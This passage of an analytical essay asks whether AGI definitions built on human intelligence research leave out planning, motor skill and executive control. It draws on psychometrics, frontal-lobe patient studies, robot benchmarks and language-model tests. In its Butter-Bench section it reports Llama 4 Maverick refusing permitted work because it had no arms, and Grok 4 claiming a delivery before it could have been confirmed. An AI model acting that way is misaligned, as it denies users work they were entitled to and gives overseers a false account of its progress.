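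The general factor is large enough to include such an ability. Carroll estimated that the general factor typically makes up about half of the variance a cognitive test shares with other tests, and his critics think it makes up more. In *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies*, Benson, Beaujean and colleagues (2018) reanalysed some of his datasets with newer methods. They concluded that in most of these datasets he had probably extracted too many broad factors, and that almost all of the broad factors had little or no relevance beyond general intelligence.

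In people, then, a test may measure attention control well without scoring it separately. It's risky to assume that the test also measures it in a machine. Carroll argued that factors are at most "sources of variance" or useful abstractions that help explain scores, not physical things. If people who concentrate well do better at figure matrices, concentration is a source of variance in human scores. But a program that solves each matrix in a fraction of a second, with nothing to distract it, might score high without needing the concentration that helps people do well.

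### Tasks too long for a test session

Some abilities, such as planning, involve tasks that take far longer than a testing session. Kyllonen lists planning and foresight among the many functions for which the US Army Air Force wrote tests during the Second World War. But in a few minutes, or even a few hours, people can only produce a plan or a small part of one. A test that short can't show how someone organising an event decides what to save when, over the course of a month, the caterer cancels and two guests fall out.

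To identify a long-horizon planning factor from real projects, researchers would need several hundred people to complete several projects each. If 300 people each did three one-month projects, the work would take 75 person-years. The researchers would also have to give everyone comparable projects with comparable setbacks, and prevent them from getting help from other people.

School marks, which some of Carroll's datasets included, are a partial measure of planning because they often reflect months of work. A pupil who never plans her revision will probably get worse marks. But marks also depend on what she already knew, how well she reasons, and whether her parents supervised her work, so they don't isolate planning. Questionnaires about how organised people are in daily life record someone's opinion of a person's planning, not whether the plans worked.

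### Why omissions do less harm when people are tested

These gaps have been tolerable in human testing because examiners can assume that the people they test have many basic abilities. A law firm that gives applicants a reasoning test doesn't check whether they can find the office again on their second day, remember on Thursday what a client said on Monday, or notice that they have misread a question. Nearly all applicants can do these things reasonably well, and the firm wants to know how applicants differ. Mashburn and colleagues note that intelligence, as most psychologists understand it, is "inherently a differential concept".

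Where people do differ, correlations help the firm estimate abilities it doesn't test. Suppose that reasoning correlates at 0.5 with one of these abilities, and that both follow a bell curve. An applicant two standard deviations above average in reasoning will, on average, be one standard deviation above average in the other ability. She has only about a one in eight chance of being below average in it. The firm will sometimes be wrong about an applicant, but it will do much better than guessing.

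The firm assumes that applicants are close to the human average (μ in the factor model) on skills that nearly everyone has, and it uses the human covariances (Σ) to make an educated guess about their other skills. It hasn't measured μ or Σ itself, and both describe a population of people. A machine doesn't belong to that population, so its reasoning score gives no reason to assume that it is near the human average on an untested skill, or that its abilities correlate as human abilities do. Hernández-Orallo made a related point about the specialised systems of 2016, which did tasks that require intelligence in people without being intelligent themselves.

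The assumptions can fail even for people, as they do for some patients with brain injuries. But a doctor usually knows about the injury and can order other tests. There is no normal condition to compare a new kind of machine with, and it could have a serious deficit in any ability the tester leaves out.

This argument shows only that the correlations found in humans can't settle whether a machine with a high reasoning score lacks some other ability. Researchers could still settle that question by studying machines.

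### Correlations among language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for such correlations among machines in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*. They analysed the scores of 591 models on twelve tests, which they matched to four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, domain-specific knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The scores correlated positively and yielded a general factor, much as people's scores do. Models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) tended to score higher on this factor. Those models are old now, but the finding suggests a serious reply to the shared-baseline argument. If abilities also rise together in machines, a model that does very well on the abilities in a definition of AGI may be good at the omitted ones too.

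Later work supports part of this reply. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, again found a large general dimension across many benchmarks. He also found a smaller second dimension, on which high-scoring models tended to be strong at agentic tasks (those in which a model takes many actions towards a goal) and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. General capability therefore partly predicts performance on agentic tasks, but two models with the same general capability can still differ at them.

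Neither result is much evidence about abilities that the benchmarks don't test. None of the four abilities that Ilić and Gignac studied involves moving a body, working on a project for a month or choosing what to do. Their general factor may arise partly because larger models, which often train on more text, do better on many text-based tests at once. There is no particular reason to expect a larger model or more text to improve a robot's grip as well.

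Factor analysis can miss an ability that all the machines in a sample lack, just as it can miss one that all people have. If all 591 models had taken the cup-carrying test and scored between 0 and 2, their scores would have had almost no variance, and so almost no covariance with scores on any other test. The general factor would have looked just as strong as it did without the test.

The AGI scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are another reason for caution. The total more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the scores for three of the ten domains (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed) didn't change. Two models from one company are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out.

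The reply is therefore weaker the more an ability differs from those in the benchmarks. To extend it to motor skill, for example, researchers would have to give many models control of the same robot and compare their performance with their scores on other tests. If the correlation were high, researchers could reasonably rely on it for similar models, but a model built or trained very differently would need testing again.

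## Motor skill, tested on robots run by language models

Edwin Fleishman, another American psychologist, specialised in the motor skills that Carroll left aside. In the 1950s, while working for the US Air Force, he factor-analysed people's scores on dozens of tests that used mechanical apparatus. In one, the Complex Coordination Test, people moved a stick and pedals like those of an aeroplane to match patterns of lights.

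### Motor factors in people

Chaiken, Kyllonen and Tirre (1999), in *Organization and Components of Psychomotor Ability*, credit Fleishman with about eleven separate psychomotor factors. These include multilimb coordination, which is using the hands and feet together, as when a driver presses the clutch and changes gear. Rate control is timing a movement to meet something whose speed or direction is changing. Response orientation is quickly choosing the right movement when different signals require different ones.

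Much of this list is still in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Abilities* has 52 entries: 21 cognitive abilities, 12 sensory, 10 psychomotor and 9 physical. The physical abilities include strength, stamina and balance, while the psychomotor abilities involve controlling movements and objects. Lifting a heavy box depends mostly on muscle, but rate control, a psychomotor ability, also depends on predicting where a moving object will be.

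Psychologists commonly considered psychomotor ability distinct from intelligence, but Fleishman's early work didn't establish how much of it cognitive ability could explain. He also spread his tests over a decade of overlapping studies because giving them all to one group of people would have cost too much.

Chaiken and his co-authors, including Kyllonen, who later wrote the OECD chapter, ran a study closer to the one Fleishman couldn't afford. They gave 161 young adults 18 psychomotor tests on a computer with a joystick and pedals, along with tests of working memory, induction, learning, timing and mental speed. The psychomotor tests covered four of Fleishman's factors, but the scores showed a single general psychomotor factor instead of four separate ones. This factor correlated at 0.67 with general cognitive ability and at 0.32 with a separate ability to keep track of time, which together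 account for about 55% of its variance (0.67² + 0.32²).

Chaiken and colleagues reanalysed Fleishman's 1954 data and found that 39 of his 40 tests loaded significantly on a general factor, although some of his narrower factors remained. *An investigation of the factor analytic approach*, a thesis from Aston University, also concluded that his findings were partly an artifact of approximate methods.

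The old view that motor skill has little to do with intelligence therefore looks too strong. But Chaiken and colleagues acknowledge that their tests did not emphasize strength, steadiness or dexterity. The overlap might be smaller for threading a needle than for steering a dot around a screen, and even on their tests nearly half of the variation had some other source.

Fleishman and Hempel (1954), in *Changes in Factor Structure of a Complex Psychomotor Test*, analysed scores from eight stages of practice on the Complex Coordination Test, together with scores on 18 other tests. The factors behind good performance changed systematically as people practised, and fewer of them mattered by the end. Beginners' and experts' scores on the same test therefore partly reflect different abilities.

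How practice changes the role of general intelligence is less clear. CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, outlines a theory by the psychologist Phillip Ackerman in which general ability matters most at the start, while people are still working out a strategy, and less as they practise. Chaiken and colleagues did not find this decline when participants took four of the tests seven times each. In one test, people shot down 31% of the helicopters in the first session and 79% in the last. Across the four tests, the link with mental speed rose from 0.10 to 0.41, but the link with general cognitive ability stayed between 0.63 and 0.77. Each session lasted only eight to ten minutes, which may have been too short for the decline to appear. Either way, a motor test for a machine has to specify how much practice the machine gets, because a first attempt partly measures how quickly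 it works out what to do.

### Hardware, control and reasoning

Carrying a cup of tea across a room involves at least three layers. The hardware is the body, including its muscles or motors and its senses. Low-level control turns a decision such as "lift the cup" into a stream of small adjustments to the joints and grip. Embodied reasoning means working out what to do in the room, such as going around the far side of the table because a toddler is on the near side.

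Robotics companies often divide their software in a similar way. A language model decides what the robot should do next, and a vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into motor commands.

Hendrycks and colleagues' appeal to "actuators or sensors" puts motor skill in the hardware layer. Giving a person and an AI system control of the same robot would test this. If the person succeeds at a task and the AI system fails, the hardware is good enough for that task, and the problem is in one of the other two layers.

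### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real-world jobs, made such a comparison in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). It put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. At each step the model received the latest images and a map, then chose one of seven actions: drive a certain distance, turn, go to a point on the map, take a photograph, send a message, wait or return to the charging dock.

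Three people operated the same robot as the models, using the same tools through a web page. They couldn't see the robot directly, and they didn't know the tasks or the layout of the building beforehand. Each model tried each task five times. The table gives success rates for the three best models and the people.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find some packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
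| Say which package probably contains butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk, and ask or keep looking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Collect the butter, deliver it and return to the dock within 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
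| **Average** | **40%** | **37%** | **30%** | **95%** |

The other three models scored 27%, 23% and 7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11, so the order of the leading models means little. The gap between the models and the people is much too large to attribute to the small number of attempts. The figure for people waiting is less certain, because the paper gives it as 67% in its results and 50% in its discussion of limitations.

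When a model had to reach the kitchen in short moves, it tended to pick points on a straight line to the target, ignoring the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude's 60% on this task to luck, because repeated failed attempts could leave the robot drifting around a corner until the kitchen was within range. In the search for the butter, Claude tentatively identified the right bag, turned the robot to get a better view, lost sight of the packages and ended the search. Grok 4 once announced that it had delivered the butter, and six seconds later it sent the robot back to its dock, before anyone could have replied.

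Some models also had trouble with the limits of the robot's body. One drove the robot towards stairs until the researchers explained that it had wheels. Even after that, a model trying to warn people about stairs moved closer to photograph them and drove the robot over the edge. Llama 4 Maverick refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions said that people could put things on its tray.

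### What the human operators rule out

The people used the same robot, so its hardware can't explain why the models did so much worse. The interface probably doesn't explain it either, because Sharrock and colleagues designed it to suit language models, and the models finished their successful attempts faster than the people did. The instruction to ask questions only when necessary may have lowered the models' scores somewhat by discouraging them from asking where someone was, but it wouldn't explain a route that went through a wall.

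However, the experiment barely tests low-level control, because Sharrock and colleagues chose a robot so simple that the models needed almost none. The robot's own software avoided obstacles and navigated to a chosen point, and someone else put the butter on the tray. The models sometimes had to position the robot precisely but never had to grip anything, so a model could score 100% on Butter-Bench without being able to pick up an object.

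Butter-Bench therefore mainly tests embodied reasoning, along with a good deal of social sense. The AGI score sheet tests embodied reasoning with questions about pictures, such as the one about the suitcase zipper. The Butter-Bench results raise the question of whether a model that answers such questions well can also act well in a room.

Google trained one of the six models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, specially for embodied reasoning, and Sharrock and colleagues describe it as the best model of its kind at the time. It scored 27%, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40%. The comparison isn't clean, because Google hadn't said which version of Gemini 2.5 it had started from, and the robotics model ran at about the speed of the smaller version. Still, the special training plainly didn't produce a competent robot operator, which is some evidence that such training may not be enough.

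All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some later evidence comes from BuilderBench, a simulated environment in which an agent has to learn to build structures out of blocks. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents based on some of the strongest language models of March 2026 struggled with BuilderBench's hard tasks. It hypothesizes that they explored poorly, both in trying out physical actions and in trying out ideas. This explanation concerns learning by experiment more than controlling a body.

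### Robots that fold, sort and turn keys

Low-level control has to be studied in robots that handle objects. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed such robots task by task in February 2026. Most of the robots in their manipulation results run on foundation models, which developers train on broad data before adapting them to a particular task. The data may be images and text, video, simulations or recordings of robots at work.

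The main evidence that broad training helps comes from the Toyota Research Institute, which compared a broadly trained model, after further training on the tasks, with models trained on one task each. In 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks.

Rivière and Denain collected these results, most of which come from the developers themselves:

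| Task and developer | Success rate | Speed | Shown with new objects or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins for 24 hours (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed | Yes, in other folding demonstrations |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95%, falling to 75% for harder items such as jeans | About five times slower than a person on simple items | Yes, with 50 new items in a new home |
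| Sorting packages for an hour (Figure) | About 95% | About four times slower | No |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets (ByteDance) | 83% | About five times slower | No |
| A set of difficult household challenges, including unlocking a door (Physical Intelligence) | About 52% on average | About five times slower with the key | Not with other locks |

Warehouse robots are even more reliable. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots picking items or unloading boxes succeed more than 99% of the time, but the companies that use them can arrange the building to suit the machine. Robots are far worse at assembling flat-pack furniture. The best attempt they found was a robot from Berkeley that positioned planks of a single type while a person did all the screwing.

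These numbers can't be used to rank the robots, since each developer chose its own objects, rooms and standard of success. The question in the title of the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* is hard to answer because it is difficult to tell which robot controllers are better than others. Rivière and Denain regard the ability to cope with new objects and places as the main bottleneck, and advise readers not to assume a robot has it unless the developer has shown it. A robot that unlocks a front door in a video may have learned only that lock, whereas a person who can unlock one front door can usually unlock another.

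The results also bear on the argument about actuators. Loki Robotics, which has run cleaning robots in offices and on campuses, says that many unusual situations required a person to take over by remote control. Where the person could finish the job, the robot's hardware was adequate and its software was not. This repeats the Butter-Bench comparison on a robot with an arm, but the only source is the company's account, which gives no success rates for the people or the software.

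A controller built by SkildAI can adapt when a motor jams or a limb breaks. If a robot keeps working with worse actuators, much of its skill must come from how it uses them.

Hardware still limits what these robots can do. Loki's robot has one arm and can't close a rubbish bag, and better software might not change that. Turning a key is especially hard for a robot that can't sense force, as the person who wrote the household challenges pointed out. These limits are reasons to test hardware and control separately, as O*NET roughly does for people when it lists strength apart from coordination. They don't show that control is a property of the hardware.

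### Whether AGI needs physical skill

Those who would leave physical tasks out of AGI can point to people with paralysis. Stephen Hawking did physics for decades after losing the use of his hands, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it, so it seems arbitrary to require physical ability of a machine. They can also argue on practical grounds that a software company could build a system that matched an educated adult at every kind of thinking, and it would be odd not to call it AGI because nobody had yet made a cheap, durable robot hand.

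The argument from paralysis is a good reason to leave hardware out of a definition of AGI, but it doesn't justify leaving out embodied reasoning. Someone who loses the use of their limbs still understands their physical surroundings. They can tell a helper to wait until a toddler has moved, and with a suitable interface they could probably operate the Butter-Bench robot as well as the three people who did.

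Low-level control is harder to classify. A person paralysed since birth may never have learned to tie a shoelace, and is no less intelligent for that either, so particular motor skills can't be necessary for intelligence. But many such people learn to steer a wheelchair with a chin joystick, which is also a motor skill. They can still learn to control a new device with whatever movements they can make.

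The same argument would also exclude sight and hearing, since blind people and deaf people are no less intelligent than others. Yet a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues gives each of these senses its own domain. Including them could be defended on the grounds that the standard is the usual range of abilities in a well-educated adult, not the minimum that intelligence requires, but that range also includes carrying a cup of tea. The definition therefore needs some other reason to leave out movement. The appeal to actuators doesn't supply one, because cameras and microphones are hardware too.

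Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has argued for years that physical competence is a serious test of intelligence. He has pointed out in talks and interviews that a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher without special training, and that a seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in about twenty hours. He thinks children and animals learn how the physical world works mostly by watching and acting, and that text contains only a small part of that knowledge. His argument implies that a machine that can pass a law exam but can't clear a table lacks a basic part of intelligence.

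Robots can now do some of what LeCun's examples describe. Driverless taxis carry passengers, and Figure has shown a robot loading a dishwasher, adding detergent and starting the wash. But the robot handled only larger items, not forks and knives, and Figure hasn't shown it in an unfamiliar kitchen. LeCun's examples are now more persuasive as claims about how quickly people learn and how well they adapt than about what machines can't do.

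Comparing the robots' learning speed with people's still needs care. Physical Intelligence says that it collected less than nine hours of data for most of its household challenges, which seems quicker than learning to drive, but its model had already had a great deal of other training, and the robots failed about half the time. A seventeen-year-old learning to drive also starts with an advantage, from years of practice at moving around.

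Physical skill can't be enough for general intelligence either. A squirrel can make leaps between branches that no person could, and a warehouse robot can lift boxes all day without being able to do anything else. The most informative test would measure how well a system learns to control something new. An examiner could choose an unfamiliar robot that people can already operate remotely, give the system and the people the same few hours of practice, and then test both on tasks in a building that neither has seen. Because both would control the same robot, a low score for the system would be hard to attribute to the robot's actuators.

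## Executive control, seen in patients with high IQs

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left motor skill out of their definition of AGI, but they included short tests of executive control, such as card sorting and the Stroop test. These tests may not be enough to assess executive control. Some patients with damage to the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, have high IQs and do well at card sorting, yet can't organise a shopping trip.

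### An accountant who couldn't choose a restaurant

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described one of the best-known cases in 1985. Their patient, EVR, was a successful accountant until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour and part of both frontal lobes. He then went into business with a former colleague of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt. Employers fired him because he was late and disorganised, although he still had the skills for the work. He could spend two hours getting ready in the morning, and just as long comparing restaurants' menus, seating and atmosphere without choosing one. His IQ was well above average, and he did well at card sorting.

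EVR's history shows that a high IQ doesn't guarantee an orderly life, but it is weaker evidence that he had lost executive control in particular. Damasio later argued that injuries like this one cut decisions off from emotion, and a man who feels nothing about any restaurant might well keep comparing them all evening even with his executive control intact.

Shallice and Burgess (1991) came closer to isolating the problem in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*. They studied three people whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal function. The researchers then gave them two new tests, each made up of simple jobs that the patients had to organise for themselves.

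### Six tasks and a shopping street

In the Six Elements Test, the patient has fifteen minutes for six tasks: two sets of sums, two sets of pictures to name in writing, and two journeys to describe aloud into a recorder. None of the tasks is hard, but there is too much to finish. Early items in each task earn more points than later ones, so the best plan is to do some of every task. The patient has to decide how long to spend on each, keep track of the time, and leave one task unfinished to start another.

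Patients take the Multiple Errands Test among real shops, originally on a street near a London hospital. The patient has to buy half a dozen things, such as a brown loaf and a packet of pastilles, and be at a certain place fifteen minutes after starting. The patient must also write four facts on a postcard, including the price of a pound of tomatoes and the coldest place in Britain the day before. The rules include spending as little as possible and entering a shop only to buy something. An examiner follows and counts four kinds of error: inefficiencies (such as going back to the same end of the street three times), broken rules, misunderstood errands, and errands left undone or done badly.

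All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests, typically spending too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as causes. They argued that the patients could form an intention, such as leaving the sums after three minutes, but couldn't bring it back to mind later without a cue in front of them.

IQ tests rarely require people to keep track of several goals and decide when to switch between them. In a matrix problem, the incomplete pattern stays on the page until the examinee answers, so there is no need to remember the goal. Examinees also have only one goal at a time, and the examiner tells them when time is up and moves on to the next test. In the Six Elements Test, nothing in the sums prompts the patient to switch to naming pictures. The patient has to make up a rule for switching, such as "two and a half minutes each", and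 remember to apply it while working on the tasks.

*Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Tom Manly and colleagues that supports this explanation. On a similar task, the patients did better when an occasional sound interrupted them. The sound contained no information about what to do next, so the patients must have known what they were supposed to be doing and failed to think of it at the right moment.

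Three patients are a very small sample. In *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2007), Tranel and colleagues gave close adaptations of both tests to nine patients with damage much like EVR's, in the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. They compared these patients with eight who had other frontal damage, 17 with damage further back, and 20 healthy people. In a shopping mall, the nine made significantly more errors than the healthy group and the 17 patients with damage further back, although their card sorting was no worse than that of the other patients. The Six Elements Test separated the groups less well. The nine attempted 3.7 of the six tasks on average, against 4.9 for healthy people, a gap that could be due to chance in groups of this size. Tranel and colleagues also doubted that the tests added enough to conventional ones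 to justify the time they take in a clinic.

### What the Wechsler test had missed

The high IQs of these patients are weaker evidence against IQ tests than they first seemed, because clinics mostly used the Wechsler scale. Much of a Wechsler score comes from vocabulary and general knowledge, which a person learned years before the injury and may well keep after it. In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) tested frontal patients with superior Wechsler IQs on fluid reasoning and found that they scored 20 to 60 points lower than on the Wechsler.

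Someone with an IQ of 130 is ahead of about 98% of people, while someone who scores 40 points lower is ahead of only about 25%. Some drop is expected because the two kinds of test correlate imperfectly. If the correlation is 0.7, people who score 130 on one will average 121 on the other. That nine-point drop could explain part of a 20-point gap but very little of a 60-point one.

On this view, the patients' IQs looked normal because the test gave too little weight to reasoning, and a test of fluid reasoning might have revealed the damage. Duncan and colleagues also suggested that the general factor, g, may largely reflect what the frontal lobes do.

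Other researchers have questioned the link between frontal damage and reasoning. Tranel's group used the matrix test newly added to the Wechsler scale to compare 80 patients with frontal damage and 80 with damage elsewhere, and found no particular weakness in the frontal group. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* treats the issue as controversial for this reason. The disagreement may arise partly because "frontal" is too broad a label. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues tested 80 patients and found that fluid reasoning suffered after damage to particular regions of the frontal and parietal lobes, while damage outside those regions did not predict a loss. A group of frontal patients whose injuries mostly missed those regions could therefore reason normally.

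### Card sorting and the hotel desk

If poor reasoning explains the patients' other failures, a patient and a healthy person with the same reasoning score should do equally well on an executive test. Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010) checked this on a range of tests in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*. They measured fluid reasoning with the Culture Fair test, a set of problems about geometrical figures. In their first experiment, 44 frontal patients averaged 91 and 33 healthy people averaged 104, although the patients' estimated IQs before their injuries were similar to those of the healthy group.

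One of the tests was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In the usual version, the person sorts cards under four key cards, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. A card with two red crosses could go with the triangle (same colour), the stars (same number) or the yellow crosses (same shape). The examiner says only "right" or "wrong", so the person has to find the rule by trial and error. After a run of correct answers, the examiner changes the rule without saying so, and the person has to give up the old rule and find the new one. Frontal patients are known for continuing to use the old rule, an error called perseveration.

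Roca and colleagues used a shorter version with up to 48 cards, in which the examiner says when the rule changes but not what the new rule is. Patients made 12.9 errors on average and healthy people made 8.0, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for reasoning.

They gave a second set of tests to 21 of the patients and 25 new healthy people. It included the Hotel Task, a more lifelike relative of the Six Elements Test. The person sits at a desk with five jobs from a hotel office: making up bills, sorting coins, looking up telephone numbers, sorting conference labels and proofreading. They have fifteen minutes to try all five, which is not enough to finish any of them. To see the time, they must lift a cover off the clock. They must also open the garage doors after six minutes and close them after twelve. The main score is the number of seconds by which the time spent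 on each job differs from an even three minutes, added up over the five jobs.

The table lists the tests on which the patients did significantly worse. In the third column of figures, a higher number means that good reasoners did better on the test.

| Test | Patients | Healthy people | Correlation with reasoning | Deficit left after adjusting for reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | 0.61 | No |
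| Saying words that begin with F, A or S (words in three minutes) | 34 | 42 | 0.56 | No |
| Gambling with four decks of cards (safe minus risky choices) | −1.2 | 13.8 | 0.51 | No |
| Hotel Task (seconds away from an even split) | 585 | 319 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Tapping once after one tap but not after two (out of 3) | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Ending a sentence with an unrelated word (out of 6) | 3.9 | 5.0 | 0.32 | Yes |
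| Explaining proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Spotting a tactless remark in a story (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | 0.31 | Yes |

The difference in Hotel scores is large in practice. A person would score about 585 seconds by spending nearly eight minutes on one job and dividing the other seven minutes among the remaining four jobs. The healthy average of 319 seconds corresponds to spending less than six minutes on the longest job.

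A rough calculation shows why reasoning explains card sorting but not the Hotel Task. If poor reasoning is the only cause of a deficit, then

$$\text{expected deficit} = r \times \text{reasoning deficit}$$

where *r* is the test's correlation with reasoning, and both deficits are in standard deviations. The patients in the first experiment were about 0.8 standard deviations behind in reasoning, so they should have been 0.61 × 0.8, or about 0.49, behind in card sorting. They were actually about 0.53 behind, so hardly anything is left to explain. If the patients in the second experiment had a similar reasoning deficit, they should have been about 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 behind on the Hotel Task. They were more than 1.1 behind. Something other than weak reasoning must account for most of that.

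Two of the other unexplained deficits involve inhibition. After a double tap, the patient has to hold back a tap that has become almost automatic. In the sentence task, the patient has to avoid the obvious last word. But explaining a proverb isn't obviously an executive task, so the deficits that reasoning doesn't account for may not all be failures of executive control.

The finding about the word task is also less secure than it looks in the table. The adjusted difference only just missed significance (*p* = 0.07), and *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that frontal patients in another sample were still significantly worse at producing words and at the Stroop test after the same kind of adjustment.

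The Hotel result has held up better. Smith and colleagues tested 32 patients with damage in many parts of the brain and 30 healthy people on a nine-minute version with three jobs. The patients were 335 seconds away from an even split of their time, compared with 158 seconds for the healthy people. The difference was again significant after adjusting for reasoning.

Smith and colleagues also tried to isolate one possible cause, becoming absorbed in a task. On a computer, people switched between judging pictures and judging words whenever the corners of a small blue square changed. Healthy people switched equally fast after four or twelve turns at the same task. Patients took about two-thirds of a second longer to switch after twelve turns than after four. Reasoning ability did not explain this slowing either.

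Smith and colleagues suggest that lifelike tasks combine so many processes that patients can fail them in many ways. One patient might lose track of time, for example, while another works too slowly. In their patients, performance on the Hotel Task, the switching task and a test of everyday decisions was mostly uncorrelated, and the worst-affected patients had damage in widely scattered places. They offer this explanation instead of proposing a distinct ability for managing open-ended work that CHC theory has overlooked.

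If that is correct, factor analysis will never produce an "open-ended control" factor, because the tests have no single ability in common. People would still differ in whether they could run a hotel desk, but the only way to measure this would be to have them run one. The sample is too small to settle the question. Among the patients, the correlation between the Hotel Task and speed on the everyday decisions was 0.31, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.6.

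### Inhibition, switching and updating in healthy people

Brain injuries can damage several abilities at once simply because the regions that support them are close together. Studies of healthy people don't have this problem. For *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (2000), Akira Miyake, Naomi Friedman and colleagues tested 137 American college students on nine short tasks, three for each of three proposed functions.

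Inhibition means holding back a strong response, as in the Stroop test. Switching means moving between tasks. *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* describes a switching task in which a person sees a number and a letter together and judges either whether the number is odd or whether the letter is a vowel, depending on where the pair appears. Updating means replacing old information in memory with new. The n-back test on the AGI score sheet is an updating task because the items to remember change at every step.

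Miyake and colleagues used factor analysis to estimate what the three tasks for each function had in common, which removes much of the error in single tasks. *Binet’s Error*, a paper on how intelligence develops, reports that the three resulting factors correlated with one another at between 0.42 and 0.63. Squaring these correlations shows that any two of the functions shared between 18% and 40% of their variance, so they are related but distinct. A single score for "executive control" would hide real differences between people, at least among students. It would hide even more if patients like EVR are typical, because none of the nine tasks required anyone to manage several jobs at once.

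In *Not All Executive Functions Are Related to Intelligence* (2006), Friedman, Miyake and colleagues then compared the same three functions with intelligence in 234 young adult twins. Updating correlated with fluid intelligence at roughly 0.6, inhibition at only about 0.3, and switching lower still. Once they allowed for the overlap among the three functions, only updating still predicted intelligence.

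A high reasoning score is therefore good evidence that a person can update working memory, but poor evidence of how well they resist habits or switch tasks. Working memory already has its own place in CHC theory and its own domain in the AGI definition, so reasoning scores best cover the part of executive control that was least likely to be left out.

These results seem to conflict with those from the patients. Miyake and colleagues had found that students who were good at switching tended to make fewer perseverative errors at card sorting. Yet switching has little to do with fluid intelligence, while Roca and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between card sorting and reasoning. This is probably because card sorting involves more than switching. The instructions for the number and letter task give both rules, and the person only has to switch between them. In card sorting, the person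 has to work out the rule from a series of "rights" and "wrongs", which is a small problem in induction. Roca and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since their 0.61 was for total errors, and the correlation between reasoning and the percentage of perseverative errors was only half as large.

Paul Jewsbury, Stephen Bowden and Kevin Duff made the strongest case that nothing is missing from CHC theory. In *The Cattell–Horn–Carroll Model of Cognition for Clinical Assessment* (2016), they reanalysed nine datasets in which patients or healthy people had taken the usual clinical tests, including tests of executive function. CHC's broad abilities fitted the scores well in all nine. The executive tests fell under existing abilities such as reasoning, memory and speed, so no separate executive factor was needed.

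This is good evidence against adding a new broad ability for card sorting and similar tests. It has less bearing on the patients who failed in the shopping street. The nine datasets came from standard clinical batteries, and two of Shallice and Burgess's three patients could do well on tests of that sort. Reanalysing those datasets can't show what the Multiple Errands test would have added.

The results from patients and healthy people therefore conflict less than they first appear to. In people, reasoning scores predict well the ability to find a rule from feedback and to keep working memory up to date. They are much weaker predictors of the ability to hold back a habitual response, and weakest for remembering, without a prompt, that there is something else to do.

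### Language models on card sorting and the Stroop test

In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (2025), Guangfu Hao, Frédéric Alexandre and Shan Yu tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on card sorting. The models matched or beat people when they received the cards as written descriptions and were told to reason step by step. Changing the form of the cards or the instructions could make their performance much worse.

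A few months later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a newer and generally stronger model, no credit for card sorting. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the way the test was given and the pass mark may have differed. But they show that "passes card sorting" means little without a description of how the test was given. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems, recommends using several tasks in different formats for each ability, because quirks of a single format can raise or lower a score.

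Hao and colleagues also told the models to act as a patient with poor cognitive flexibility, and the models produced errors like those of real patients. They took this as a sign that the models' way of switching between rules may resemble the brain's. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned from textbooks and papers that describe both the test and the typical errors. If so, a good score may partly reflect knowing what the Wisconsin test is, and no clinician would accept such a score from a person who had read the manual.

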